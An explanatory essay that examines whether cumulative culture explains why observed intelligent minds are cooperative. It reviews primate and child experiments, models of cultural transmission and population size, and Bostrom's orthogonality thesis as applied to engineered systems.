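# Cumulative culture as a selection effect on which intelligent minds are observed

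## The argument and its terms

Cumulative culture is knowledge that people learn from one another and improve over generations, until no individual could reinvent it alone. Examples include algebra, vaccines and the bow and arrow. Many anthropologists, biologists and psychologists think it explains why humans, alone among animals, built laboratories and rockets. Their theory complicates efforts to learn about intelligence in general by studying humans. If evolution produced scientific minds through cooperative learning, anyone who looks for scientific minds will find cooperators, whether or not intelligence itself has anything to do with cooperation. This bias is a selection effect, meaning that the way cases come to be observed favours some kinds over others.

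Humans are the only known builders of advanced technology and the only creatures known to ask questions about minds. They also share food well beyond the family, teach, and raise their young together, all of which other apes do much less. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) describes chimpanzees as living in dominance hierarchies, often clashing with neighbouring groups, and passing on their harder skills mostly from mother to infant. Hunter-gatherer families move every 16 days on average and live among unrelated people. A male chimpanzee may see about 20 different adult males use tools in his lifetime, compared with over 300 for a hunter-gatherer.

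It would be easy to conclude that high intelligence and good will go together. The following argument blocks that step:

1. Intelligence of the kind that builds technology and asks questions arose through cumulative culture.
2. Cumulative culture needed cooperative social learning.
3. So all the minds of this kind that anyone has observed are prosocial to some degree, meaning that they do things that benefit others.
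4. This is a fact about the route by which those minds arose, and not about intelligence.
5. So it need not hold for engineered systems, meaning mind-like systems that come from design and training instead of biological evolution.

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical claims about what happened in the human lineage, and fossils, stone tools and experiments on living animals can all count against them. Premise 3 has the form of a deduction, though nobody needs premises 1 and 2 to know that humans help each other. Those two premises explain why humans do so, and the explanation would apply to any other species that had evolved the same way.

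Premises 4 and 5 are inferences. Premise 4 is the weaker of the two because it doesn't follow from the first three. Cooperative learning might be one of several routes to technology or the only one, and how far the history of a single lineage can distinguish these cases is a question for probability theory. Premise 5 does follow from premise 4, but only as the claim that an engineered system need not be cooperative. Such a system could still turn out cooperative for other reasons.

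The case for premise 1 comes mainly from students of cultural evolution. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, argue that human cleverness comes from information that communities share over generations, not from raw brainpower. They note that several people have often arrived at the same idea independently (calculus, the telephone, natural selection), which suggests that its parts were already in circulation. They argue that the 56 billion neurons the human lineage added over about two million years served mostly for learning from others and teaching them. They apply the idea to questions as well as tools. Societies differ over whether a dream counts as evidence, and some treat speculation about other people's mental states as taboo, so even the habit of asking about minds may be something particular cultures encourage.

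*What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) describes two groups who do not accept this. One group studies traditions that spread because people find them intuitively attractive, and holds that much of human culture never goes beyond what one person could reconstruct alone. The other group, evolutionary psychologists, attributes complex behaviour to genetic evolution and to individuals who are good at solving problems. If the second group is right, intelligence could have come first, and its link to cooperation would need a different explanation. Another objection, which appears in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, is that large brains and group living both burden a primate, so the exchange of information alone seems unlikely to explain why they evolved.

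Migliano and Vinicius offer a mechanism for premise 2. A learner picks up a complex skill by watching closely for a long time, and a low-ranking chimpanzee gets few chances to sit beside a dominant one. Young chimpanzees copy quite precisely when a tolerant mother lets them watch, so Migliano and Vinicius attribute the problem to hierarchy rather than ability. This is decent evidence that cooperation helped, but weaker evidence that it was needed. Mesoudi and Thornton report an experiment in which homing pigeons flew in pairs while the experimenters kept replacing the more experienced bird with a naive one. After five such generations, the pairs flew shorter routes than lone birds or unchanging pairs did. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reports similar improvements in simulated navigators without sophisticated communication. The pigeons improved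 their routes without being generous to one another, but whether such cases refute premise 2 depends on what counts as cumulative culture.

### Social learning and culture

Biologists commonly define social learning as learning that depends on observing or interacting with others or their products. *Predator or provider?*, a paper on how wild animals respond to people, uses a version of this definition. Because it includes products, an animal can learn socially with no teacher or companion present. Chimpanzees and bonobos, for example, can learn to soak up water with moss by picking up sponges that others have thrown away. Some psychologists use a narrower definition, and *Learning from others is good, with others is better* gives memorising events from a history book as an example of learning alone. The broader definition counts the reader of that book as a social learner because somebody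 wrote it. It would also count an engineered system that learned everything it knew from human writing, which the narrower definition would class as a solitary learner.

Culture is the information or patterns of behaviour that members of a group acquire through social learning. Many animals have culture by this definition, as *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* shows. The best-known case is probably the Japanese macaques described in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*. In 1953 a young female, Imo, began to rinse the sand off sweet potatoes in a stream, and within a decade macaques were dipping the potatoes in the sea between bites.

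Mesoudi and Thornton count culture as cumulative if an individual changes a behaviour, others learn the change socially, the change improves performance, and the cycle repeats with further improvement. Homing pigeons meet these criteria. The paper also lists features that Mesoudi and Thornton could find only in humans: skills that depend on earlier skills, lineages that branch, recombination across the branches, old devices put to new uses, and inventions that create new problems to solve, as the car did for tyre makers. A pigeon's route has one fixed optimum, the straight line home, so improvement stops once the birds fly it.

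So if the pigeon result holds up, premise 2 fails for the minimal kind of cumulative culture. It remains unsettled for the open-ended kind, which premise 1 requires. The usual slogan, knowledge that no individual could invent alone, also separates humans from other animals less cleanly than people once supposed, since the bumblebee paper claims such knowledge for an insect.

The cultural intelligence hypothesis connects all this to brains. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* records two versions of it. Whiten and van Schaik introduced the name for the idea that culture drove the growth of brains in great apes. Others later used it for the claim that humans evolved special skills for taking part in culture. The general version holds that, in any species, richer chances to learn socially will select for intelligence.

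### Four things that go by the name of prosociality

Prosociality is behaviour that benefits others. For comparing species, Kopp, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2024) give a narrower definition in *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*: the act benefits another individual, the actor intends that benefit, and nobody forces the actor. The motive can vary, so an animal that gives in the hope of a return qualifies, as does one that attacks a predator to protect its group. Prosociality is reactive when it answers a request or a sign of need, and proactive when there is neither. Among monkeys and apes, unprompted giving of food is rare outside the marmosets and tamarins, small monkeys that call their young over and wait with food until the young take it.

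People run together at least four things under this heading, and the argument looks different for each of them.

The weakest is social tolerance, the willingness to let others come close, watch and share resources without aggression. Two monkeys that eat from the same pile give each other nothing, so *The perception of prosocial agents by chimpanzees and humans* classes feeding side by side as neutral. Bonobos get on better with other groups than chimpanzees do, yet *Adult bonobos show no prosociality* reports that they showed none in two standard tests. Tolerance may still be most of what a learner needs, since it lets the learner get close enough to see. According to *Cofeeding tolerance in chimpanzees depends on group composition*, some researchers suspect that it came before humanity's more active forms of kindness. Tolerance does not imply equality. Migliano and Vinicius treat flat hierarchies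 and tolerance as going together, but in *Despotism promotes dyadic cooperation through enhanced interdependencies in non-human primate societies* the more despotic macaque societies tended to feed together more tolerantly than the egalitarian ones. Researchers measure tolerance in different ways, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Sharing information, which includes teaching, telling and pointing, differs from sharing food because the giver still has the information afterwards. It is therefore possible between people who would never part with a meal. Warneken and Tomasello (2009), in *Varieties of altruism in children and chimpanzees*, describe 12-month-old infants who point out a lost object to an adult who is searching for it. In the studies the paper cites, apes that have learned a language system from humans use it for requests more than 95% of the time.

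Sharing resources can leave the giver with less. In one experiment that Warneken and Tomasello review, a chimpanzee could pull a rope that brought food to itself alone or another that brought the same food to itself and a piece to a neighbour. The chimpanzees chose at random, although feeding the neighbour did not reduce their own food. Children of 18 months also chose at random in a version of the task. At 25 months they favoured the option that fed both, but only if the adult recipient had said aloud that she wanted the food.

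Concern for others' welfare is a motive, so it can't be observed directly. *The emergence of human prosociality* (Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt, 2014) distinguishes it from behaviour that merely benefits others. Very simple computer programs can behave generously in repeated games, though no one thinks they care. Chimpanzees will unlatch a door so that a groupmate can reach food, and they do it more often than when the groupmate is absent or struggling with a different door. This is evidence against the idea that they just like playing with latches, but it doesn't establish concern. Jensen and colleagues point out that the chimpanzees may simply find a begging neighbour annoying. The evidence is somewhat better for children. Jensen and colleagues cite a study that used two-year-olds' pupils to measure arousal, which suggests that the children wanted to see a person get help and did not much mind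 who gave it.

Relying heavily on the contrast between children and apes is risky. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* compares the helping experiments and finds that chimpanzees in similar settings perform much as children do. Children and chimpanzees differ more in sharing and informing, which is another reason not to treat prosociality as a single quantity.

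Premise 3 therefore has several readings. Humans show all four of these things, but the theory about the route explains some better than others. It gives a clear reason to expect tolerance, a fair reason to expect information sharing, and much less reason to expect concern for everybody's welfare. That concern might have come from another source, such as cooperative breeding. *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance* (Burkart, 2015) reports that tolerance and proactive prosociality are highest in the primates that share infant care.

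### Two meanings of intelligence

Intelligence can mean flexible problem-solving, which many animals have to some degree. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, tested this ability by giving puzzles to zoo orang-utans of two species. Intelligence can also mean the capacity for open-ended technology, which only humans have shown. Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, distinguishes two ways people can advance technology. They can improve a device that relies on an effect they already exploit, as when they put a sharper edge on a flint, or they can put a new effect to work, as the first potters did with heat and clay. Derex thinks the growing stock of exploited effects keeps human technology from reaching a ceiling.

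Dolphins show how much the two meanings can differ. In Nautilus' *Life Beyond Human Has to Play by the Rules* (2021), the Cambridge zoologist Arik Kershenbaum says that dolphins have great social intelligence and complex alliances but will never be technological, because they have no hands and technology would give them no advantage. He adds that other planets may be full of such animals, but that radio telescopes would never detect them: "In some ways we're condemned to find life that's like us." This is the same selection effect, with technology as the filter. Dolphins also cooperate, however, so their case doesn't help separate intelligence from cooperation.

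Kershenbaum also told the University of Cambridge that the reasons for cooperation on Earth ought to apply on other worlds, because evolution everywhere works on the success of offspring. This argument is about evolved minds, so it gives no reason to expect cooperation from a system that never had ancestors or offspring.

### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that, in principle, nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. The philosopher Bostrom (2012) introduced it in *The Superintelligent Will*, using "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends.

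Bostrom distinguishes evolved from engineered minds, as premises 4 and 5 do. He writes that an intelligent alien from a social species might well be loyal to its group and resent free-riders, whereas an artificial mind need not care about such things and might want only to count the grains of sand on a particular island. He adds that he is talking about logical possibility. The thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a very intelligent system any goal one liked.

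Although premise 5 follows directly from the thesis, the anthropology is useful for answering anyone who doubts the thesis because humans, the cleverest creatures known, are also unusually cooperative. A sample gathered in this way would show that pattern whether the thesis were true or false.

The thesis still doesn't fit the argument perfectly. It concerns final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake, and much cooperation doesn't depend on those. An agent that cared for nobody could trade, keep the peace and swap information because it benefited from doing so. Bostrom even describes an agent that makes keeping its commitments a final goal so that partners will trust it. Of the four things called prosociality, then, the thesis casts most doubt on concern for others' welfare.

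Another mismatch concerns intelligence. Bostrom's definition describes the reasoning of a single agent, which is closer to flexible problem-solving than to open-ended technology. If Henrich and Muthukrishna are right, open-ended technology comes from large, connected networks of people, and even a highly skilled reasoner might make little progress toward it alone. The thesis leaves open whether an engineered system could do what those networks do without partners.

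## How knowledge accumulates across generations

To build up technology, a network of people has to come up with improvements and avoid forgetting the ones it already has. The main models of this process suggest that forgetting is the bigger problem.

Someone invents a technique, and other people copy it, usually with mistakes. Some techniques disappear because nobody learns them or because the last person who knew them dies. Someone modifies a surviving technique or combines it with another, and the next learners begin from the new version. In 1994 the psychologist Michael Tomasello compared this process to a ratchet, which turns forward and doesn't slip back. *Human Cumulative Culture* (Dean, Vale and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of the cotton gin that Whitney patented in 1794. Whitney could draw on a long line of Indian machines that did the same job for a different type of cotton,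 and on farm and milling machinery already in use, so he had much less to invent than people tend to imagine.

A group that learns to recognise ten more edible plants knows more, but no single piece of its knowledge has improved, so Dean and colleagues don't count this as cumulative culture. They do count some small laboratory examples. The psychologists Caldwell and Millen had people build paper planes, or towers of uncooked spaghetti and plasticine, while newcomers gradually replaced the earlier builders. The planes flew farther and the towers got taller. Builders changed the tower design less when the experimenters put each tower in front of a desk fan before measuring it, so risk may slow cumulative improvement. In another experiment, people learned invented words for moving coloured shapes, and each person's answers became the next person's lessons. The words became more regular and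 the errors fell, in some chains of learners to zero. Knowledge can apparently improve by becoming easier to copy, without becoming more complex.

### How much loss a culture can survive

Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated the whole cycle to find out which part matters most. A simulated group starts with two traits from a pool of ten "seed" traits, the only ones it can invent from scratch. At each step, the group invents a seed trait, combines two traits it already has, modifies a trait (possibly keeping the old version too), or loses a trait. Every trait has a usefulness score, and less useful traits are more likely to be lost. A modification changes the score by a random amount, so it can make a trait less useful.

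Instead of simulating individuals who copy one another, Lewis and Laland used the loss rate as a stand-in for transmission fidelity, meaning how much of a teacher's knowledge survives in the learner. They based this on earlier modelling in which a small gain in copying accuracy made a trait last much longer. They tried loss rates from 0.2 to 0.7, with ten runs of 5,000 steps for each combination of settings.

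When more than half of the steps were losses, the groups had very little culture and sometimes none. At exactly half, a little accumulated. At 40%, far more did, and below that culture almost always built up. The loss rate alone explained 75% of the variation in a combined measure of how many traits a group had and how complex and useful they were. The rate of combination explained 30% and the rate of modification about 10%, while the rate of invention had no significant effect.

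The threshold at one half follows almost directly from arithmetic. Each step adds or removes a trait, so a group that loses traits more often than it gains them will drift toward having none, however good its ideas are. Loss therefore has to stay below improvement, but we can infer little about real societies from the specific number. The weak effect of invention is also partly a result of the design, since nobody in the simulation can invent a complex trait outright. Lewis and Laland acknowledge this and reply that historians of technology have found few heroic inventors anyway. Doubling the pool of seed traits to twenty did not change the results much.

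Because the probabilities add up to one, a lower loss rate also means more creative steps, which might explain the effect of loss. Lewis and Laland ran a second set of simulations in which each rate varied freely. Loss was still the most important, although modification now mattered more than combination. The mixture of creative steps also mattered. At a loss rate of 0.4, a group's culture reached a ceiling when half of its creative steps were new inventions, but grew exponentially when a sixth were new inventions and the rest were combinations and modifications.

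Low loss has a drawback, because groups that modified their traits often and forgot little kept many poor versions and never settled on a best one. Lewis and Laland connect this with the harmful customs that persist in many human societies.

They conclude that other animals lack cumulative culture because the animals copy badly. A simulation can't establish this, and they note that nobody had measured transmission fidelity for any species. Experiments with people are consistent with their conclusion. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of laboratory work on cultural evolution, reports that accumulation is more likely when people can teach or talk. But Caldwell and Millen found that for a task as easy as making a paper plane, seeing the finished planes was enough for accumulation.

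### Why the capacity is hard to evolve

If accumulated knowledge is so useful, it is odd that so few species have it. *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* (Boyd and Richerson, 1996) distinguishes two ways animals come to share habits. In local enhancement, a young monkey that follows its mother ends up where certain foods are common and learns by itself to eat them. This can keep a tradition going for generations, but every animal starts from scratch, so an improvement is lost when the animal that made it dies. In observational learning, the young animal learns the action itself by watching, so it can start from the improved version.

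Boyd and Richerson think that observational learning requires special mental abilities. Cebus monkeys are clever, use tools and live in groups where they can easily watch one another, yet laboratory tests suggest that they don't learn this way. This raises the question of when natural selection would favour such abilities despite the resources they require.

In their simpler model, a skill adds D to an animal's fitness, and an animal that tries to learn it alone succeeds with probability δ. In each generation there is a probability γ that the environment changes and the old skill becomes useless. Learning alone costs C₁ and copying costs C₂. The capacity to copy also has a fixed cost, K, which the animal pays even if there is nobody worth copying. If each copier watches one member of the previous generation, a rare copier does better than its neighbours when

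δ(1 − γ)[D(1 − δ) + C₁ − C₂] > K

Once copying is common, the left side is larger, because one divides it by γ + (1 − γ)δ, which is less than one.

Suppose, for illustration, that an animal has a 1% chance of finding the skill alone, the environment changes about once in a hundred generations, and copying takes as much effort as learning alone. When copiers are rare, only 1% of the animals they watch have the skill, so selection favors the capacity to copy only if K is below about 1% of the skill's value. In a population of copiers, the skill builds up until about half of the animals have it, and selection favors the capacity if K is below about 49% of the skill's value. If K is between these two values, selection favors the capacity once it is common but not when it first appears.

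An animal in this model can still learn the whole skill alone, so Boyd and Richerson built another in which behaviour improves gradually and a lifetime of individual learning gets an animal only a small part of the way to the best behaviour. The result is similar. A rare copier gains at most the benefit of one lifetime of learning, while copiers in an established population inherit the work of many generations. Boyd and Richerson say that a species has to cross an "adaptive valley" before it sees the benefits.

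They suggest that a species might cross it by accident, because the mental abilities needed for copying evolved for another purpose. Their candidate is theory of mind, the ability to understand that others have their own beliefs and goals, which may first have helped animals predict what their groupmates would do. Predicting a rival is as useful as predicting a friend, so the first step toward cumulative culture may not have required much cooperation.

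The valley also appears in later models, but for other reasons. In the simulations of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, cumulative culture evolved widely at fidelity above about 85% if most animals were already social learners, but fidelity had to be nearly perfect if most learned alone at the start. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) finds that sloppy copying evolves under conditions that are easier to meet than those for accurate copying. Sloppy copying does well where animals seldom learn alone because doing so carries a fitness penalty, and it does better when traits are simple. That would explain why so many species learn from one another but so few build on what they learn.

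### How many learners a skill needs

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, treats the size of a population as part of its technology. In his model, everybody in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Most of them do worse than that person, but a few do better, through luck or a successful experiment. The average skill of the group then changes in each generation by

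−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The symbols mean the following:

- α is how far the typical learner falls short of the person being copied. It is large for skills that are hard to learn.
- β is how widely the learners' results scatter.
- N is the number of people who learn from one another. It can be larger than a single band if bands meet often, and smaller than the population if, say, only men make a certain tool.
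- ln N is the natural logarithm of N, and 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes from the lopsided bell curve (a Gumbel distribution) that Henrich chose for the learners' results.

The logarithm appears because each generation copies only its best member. The best of a thousand attempts tends to beat the best of a hundred, but each doubling of the group adds the same small amount. If the whole expression is positive, the skill improves, and if it is negative, people gradually lose it.

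Setting the expression to zero gives the break-even population, e raised to the power (α/β − 0.577). This is about 83 learners when α/β is 5 and about 616 when α/β is 7. Each additional unit of α/β multiplies the number by about 2.7, so a modest increase in difficulty requires a much larger population. A shrinking group can therefore forget its hardest skills while still getting better at its easy ones.

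In this model, variation in copying errors helps a skill improve. When people make very different mistakes, someone occasionally produces a better version, which everybody then copies. Errors lower the skill only to the extent that they go in the same direction, so more accurate copying is not always better.

Henrich's example of a hard skill is making the bone-tipped arrows used by the hunter-gatherers of Tierra del Fuego. Each arrow took 14 steps, seven tools (four of them made just for this purpose), four types of wood and six other materials. Small errors in straightening the wood or attaching the feathers ruined the result. One person is unlikely to work all of this out in a lifetime. Boyd and Richerson make a similar point about whole ways of life, since the !Kung live in the Kalahari desert, the Inuit on the Arctic ice and the Ache in the forests of Paraguay, all with the same kind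 of brain.

Henrich wanted to explain the case of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, they recorded a toolkit of about 24 items, while people 200 kilometres away on the mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more. At the Rocky Cape site, archaeologists found three stone tools for each bone tool from 7,000 years ago and fifteen for each from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then vanished, though stone tools got slightly better over the same period. Henrich estimates that the island had about 4,000 people and that about 800 of them would have been learning any given skill. By his formula, 800 learners can sustain a skill only if α/β is below about 7.3.

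Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and the example. They point out that people in small-scale societies seem to learn mainly from their parents, at least at first, and seldom all copy the same expert. In simulations where everyone copies a parent, or copies whatever is most common, population size has no effect. Henrich had found that if people copy their parents some of the time and the best person the rest of the time, skills change more slowly but the break-even population stays the same. So his result only requires people to look for the expert sometimes. If people instead learn from a parent and then from somebody at random, Vaesen and colleagues find no dependable effect of population size.

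Vaesen and colleagues' objection about Tasmania seems more damaging. They accept only bone points as artefacts that the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which were all harder. If the population had been too small to sustain its skills, the difficult ones should have been lost first. They add that a group that gets worse at fishing with nets can practise more, trade more or accept a smaller catch instead of switching to a simpler method.

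Eight reviewed studies tested population size alongside at least one other explanation. Two of them, one of 10 fishing and farming groups in Oceania and the other of 45 food-producing groups around the world, found that larger populations had more complex tools. The other six did not, and four of those found that tool complexity was linked only to how risky the environment was.

Laboratory experiments give Henrich's hypothesis more support. The review of experimental designs mentioned above reports that culture accumulates more readily in larger groups, and in groups that are only partly connected. The mechanism therefore seems to be real, but it is much less clear that it explains what happened in prehistory. Population size might also affect culture in a simpler way than Henrich supposed. According to *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, large populations have more inventors and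 are less likely to lose a technique by chance.

Population size may not be the only limit on cumulative culture. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* examines another limit, that knowledge takes more effort to learn as it grows more complex. Each generation then has to spend more of its effort catching up with the last. Specialisation is one way around this, because a blacksmith doesn't need to know how to weave. But the blacksmith has to get cloth from someone else, so a society that specialises needs at least enough cooperation to trade.

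### Whether humans are alone in this

The best evidence about other animals concerns chimpanzees. Some researchers think apes never copy know-how from each other. They argue that an ape that seems to have learned a technique from another has reinvented something any member of its species could invent, perhaps with a hint about where to look.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this on 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. They installed a box that worked like a vending machine. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in a hole and push the drawer back, and then peanuts came out. For three months about 75 balls lay near each box and nobody solved it, although each group once broke the lid off and ate the peanuts directly. The researchers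 then trained one adult female in each group. Over 39 sessions of two hours, 14 other chimpanzees learned to work the box, and all of them had watched a successful chimpanzee at least nine times.

The order in which the chimpanzees learned matched the record of who had watched whom, and the explanation that each had learned alone received less than 1% of the statistical support. This is good evidence that chimpanzees can learn from others something they had failed to discover on their own. However, three months is a short time, and thieves took much of the footage that would have shown how hard the chimpanzees had tried. Learning was also unreliable. One chimpanzee, Renate, watched 406 successful attempts and never succeeded. Since the technique came from human trainers and nobody improved on it, the experiment tested only the copying part of the ratchet, not the improvement part.

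Whiten, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees*, describe an experiment that comes closer to showing cumulative culture in full. Chimpanzees could reach a container of juice with various sticks and straws. The best tool was a folded tube, which they had to unfold and open by unscrewing a valve. The researchers taught one chimpanzee in each of three groups to use it, and within ten hours 7 of the other 18 could prepare the tube and drink through it. In three groups without a trained chimpanzee, 2 of 25 opened a tube, but neither drank through it.

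Later, in one of the untrained groups, a male drank through a tube that a female had already opened. When the researchers put a lid on the juice so that only the long tube would work, he watched another male unscrew the valve and combined that step with drinking through the tube. The other male learned the drinking step from him. Together they had done something very like recombination. But this happened in only one of three groups. Five chimpanzees who had faced the lid from the start never managed it, nor did five tested alone.

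Whiten and colleagues also set up food puzzles with four levels of difficulty. Groups of chimpanzees found about four times as many solutions as single chimpanzees did, but they didn't use the extra solutions to reach harder levels. Groups of young children did, and every group reached the third level, while only a handful of children working alone reached the second.

Chimpanzees may fail at this partly because they stick with what they know. Davis, Vale and colleagues (2016), in *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, trained chimpanzees to get a token out of a puzzle box in a slow way, then let 11 of them watch a companion use a quicker way. Only 2 switched. The researchers then made the slow way so awkward that it usually failed. Five of the 11 now used the quicker way, and four more did so after a human demonstrated it. Some of those that switched later combined parts of both methods.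 Of eight chimpanzees that had no trained companion to watch, only one found the quicker way.

This bears on Migliano and Vinicius's claim that hierarchy holds chimpanzees back. These chimpanzees had seen the better method many times, but habit stopped them from adopting it. A more tolerant society would have given them more chances to watch, but it isn't obvious that they would have used them. If that is right, cooperation is at most part of what chimpanzees lack, and the case that cumulative culture required cooperation is somewhat weaker.

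Other animals improve their traditions without tools. *Complex foraging behaviours in wild birds emerge from social learning* describes reintroduced populations of cranes and hoofed mammals that had mostly lost their migration routes. The animals gradually regained the routes, which became straighter over the generations, probably because young animals learned from experienced ones. This resembles the pigeon result and has the same limit. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* points out that plenty of human culture also improves this way. Builders can make a wheel roll faster over several generations without ever understanding the physics.

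Boyd, Richerson and Henrich write in *The cultural evolution of technology* that, until recently, human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those made by organisms with limited intelligence and no cultural learning. Genetic evolution can also accumulate design, without any copying between individuals. Boyd and his colleagues argue that culture's advantage is speed.

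## Tests of the cultural intelligence hypothesis in apes and children

Both versions of the cultural intelligence hypothesis imply that if our ancestors came to depend on learning from one another, human minds should show signs of it. The two versions lead researchers to look for those signs in different places.

In the human version, which the psychologists Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and their colleagues developed, the special skills are for learning from others, communicating, and working out what others want and know. Children develop these skills early and use them to learn the rest of what their society knows. On this view, culture supplies most of what separates an adult human's mind from an ape's, and a child who grew up without culture would develop little of it. Young children should therefore do much better than apes on social tasks, and about as well on tasks with objects.

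Whiten, van Schaik and Burkart proposed the general version of the cultural intelligence hypothesis. A young animal with many companions to watch picks up more skills, and this experience makes it better at solving problems alone. If the young of a species reliably have such chances, natural selection favours the animals that make the most of them. Learning from others and learning alone use many of the same mental mechanisms, so selection improves both. Sociable species should therefore be better than their solitary relatives at solving puzzles without being shown how.

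So evidence for one version is not necessarily evidence for the other. The general version even gives some reason to expect humans, who learn socially more than any other animal, to do better than apes on tasks involving objects as well as on those involving people.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orang-utans and 105 German children aged two and a half on the same 16 tasks. The chimpanzees lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo and were 10 years old on average. The orang-utans lived in a care centre in Indonesia and were 6 on average. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from reading and school. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days, with the same experimenter.

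These are the percentages of trials that each group got right:

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orang-utans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical** | | | |
| Remember where a reward is | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Track a reward that moves out of sight | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Track a reward after a rotation | 55 | 56 | 46 |
| Track a reward after it changes place | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Pick the larger amount | 71 | 66 | 64 |
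| Pick the larger amount after additions | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Find a reward by its noise | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Find a reward by the shape it gives its cover | 83 | 68 | 64 |
| Use a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Tell useful tools from useless ones | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| **Social** | | | |
| Solve a problem after a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Understand a person's hints about a hiding place | 84 | 63 | 65 |
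| Gesture to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Suit a gesture to the other's attention | 59 | 34 | 26 |
| Follow a person's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Work out what a person was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

Herrmann and colleagues averaged the tasks into six scales, and the scales into a physical score and a social score. On the physical score, children and chimpanzees both got about 68%, and orang-utans got 59%. On the social score, children got 74%, chimpanzees 36% and orang-utans 33%. If humans were cleverer in general, they should have been ahead by similar margins on both scores. Herrmann and colleagues therefore regard the result as strong support for the human version of the hypothesis.

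The averages make the pattern look neater than it is. A third of the social score comes from the social learning task, in which participants watched someone solve a problem and then tried it themselves. That task had only three trials, and without it the children's lead over the chimpanzees shrinks from 38 points to about 20. The tie on the physical score depends on the stick task, which had a single trial. Without that task, the children lead by about 5 points.

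Guessing also makes the species look more alike on the physical tasks, because an ape that understood nothing could still get a third or a half of the trials right in nine of the ten, but in only two of the six social tasks. Children still seem to have a larger advantage on the social tasks than on the physical ones, but they have some advantage on both.

Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge part of this. The children beat both ape species on the three cause-and-effect tasks that didn't require tool use. So perhaps humans are special in understanding hidden causes in general, and other people's thoughts are one kind of hidden cause. Herrmann and colleagues suspect that the ability evolved for understanding people and spread to objects later. Their experiment can't distinguish this order from the reverse, which would fit the view of the evolutionary psychologists who think individual problem-solving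 came first.

### Problems with the comparison

All the testers were human, so the apes had to interpret the gaze, gestures and intentions of another species, while the children dealt with their own species and had a parent in the room. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no significant difference when apes dealt with their own kind. They add that the children were shyer than the apes with new people and objects. They also point out that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, perhaps because dogs have in a sense evolved to live in human cultures. But dogs have no accumulated knowledge, so it must be possible to do well on some of these social tasks just by being attuned to humans.

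The apes' upbringing is harder to dismiss. How apes are raised, from deprivation to life in a human household, strongly affects how their minds develop. Herrmann and colleagues describe their apes' surroundings as the richest available in captivity. But according to *Psychological Health of Orphan Bonobos and Chimpanzees in African Sanctuaries*, Tchimpounga, the Congolese sanctuary, takes in orphans, so some of the chimpanzees had probably lost their mothers.

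Herrmann and colleagues tested children of a single age, which can show that children differ from apes by then but not why. The children had already spent two and a half years among adults who talked to them and pointed things out. Early social skills may allow children to take part in a culture, as the researchers think, but the culture may already have produced some of those skills. Separating these effects would require following children and apes as they grow up, preferably including children from societies that differ in how much adults teach.

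The choice of age also makes the tie on physical tasks hard to interpret. Human adults would presumably outperform chimpanzees on nearly every task in the table. The human version predicts only that, at some early age, children match apes on physical tasks and outperform them on social ones. The tie does not refute the general version either, because the benefits of social learning build up over childhood, and the chimpanzees had several times as many years of experience as the children.

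Later researchers have given the battery to other animals. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* mentions that bonobos' results resemble those of chimpanzees and orang-utans. It also reports that ravens match the apes, though a raven's brain is a small fraction of the size of a chimpanzee's. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* reports that monkeys also perform similarly to apes, in a study with extra control conditions. For *The lemur baseline*, researchers doubled the trials in tasks where an animal chooses between containers, so that each hiding place came up equally often.

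If ravens and monkeys do about as well as apes, either these skills are widespread or the tasks are too blunt to detect differences between species, and it is hard to tell which. Psychologists regularly check whether human intelligence tests measure what they are supposed to and give consistent results. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* describes such checks as largely missing from work on other primates. Researchers still use the battery, but the version that 99 chimpanzees took for *Corpus callosum microstructure in chimpanzees (pan troglodytes)* has 13 tasks and leaves out social learning, where the gap between children and apes was widest.

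### Sociable and solitary orang-utans

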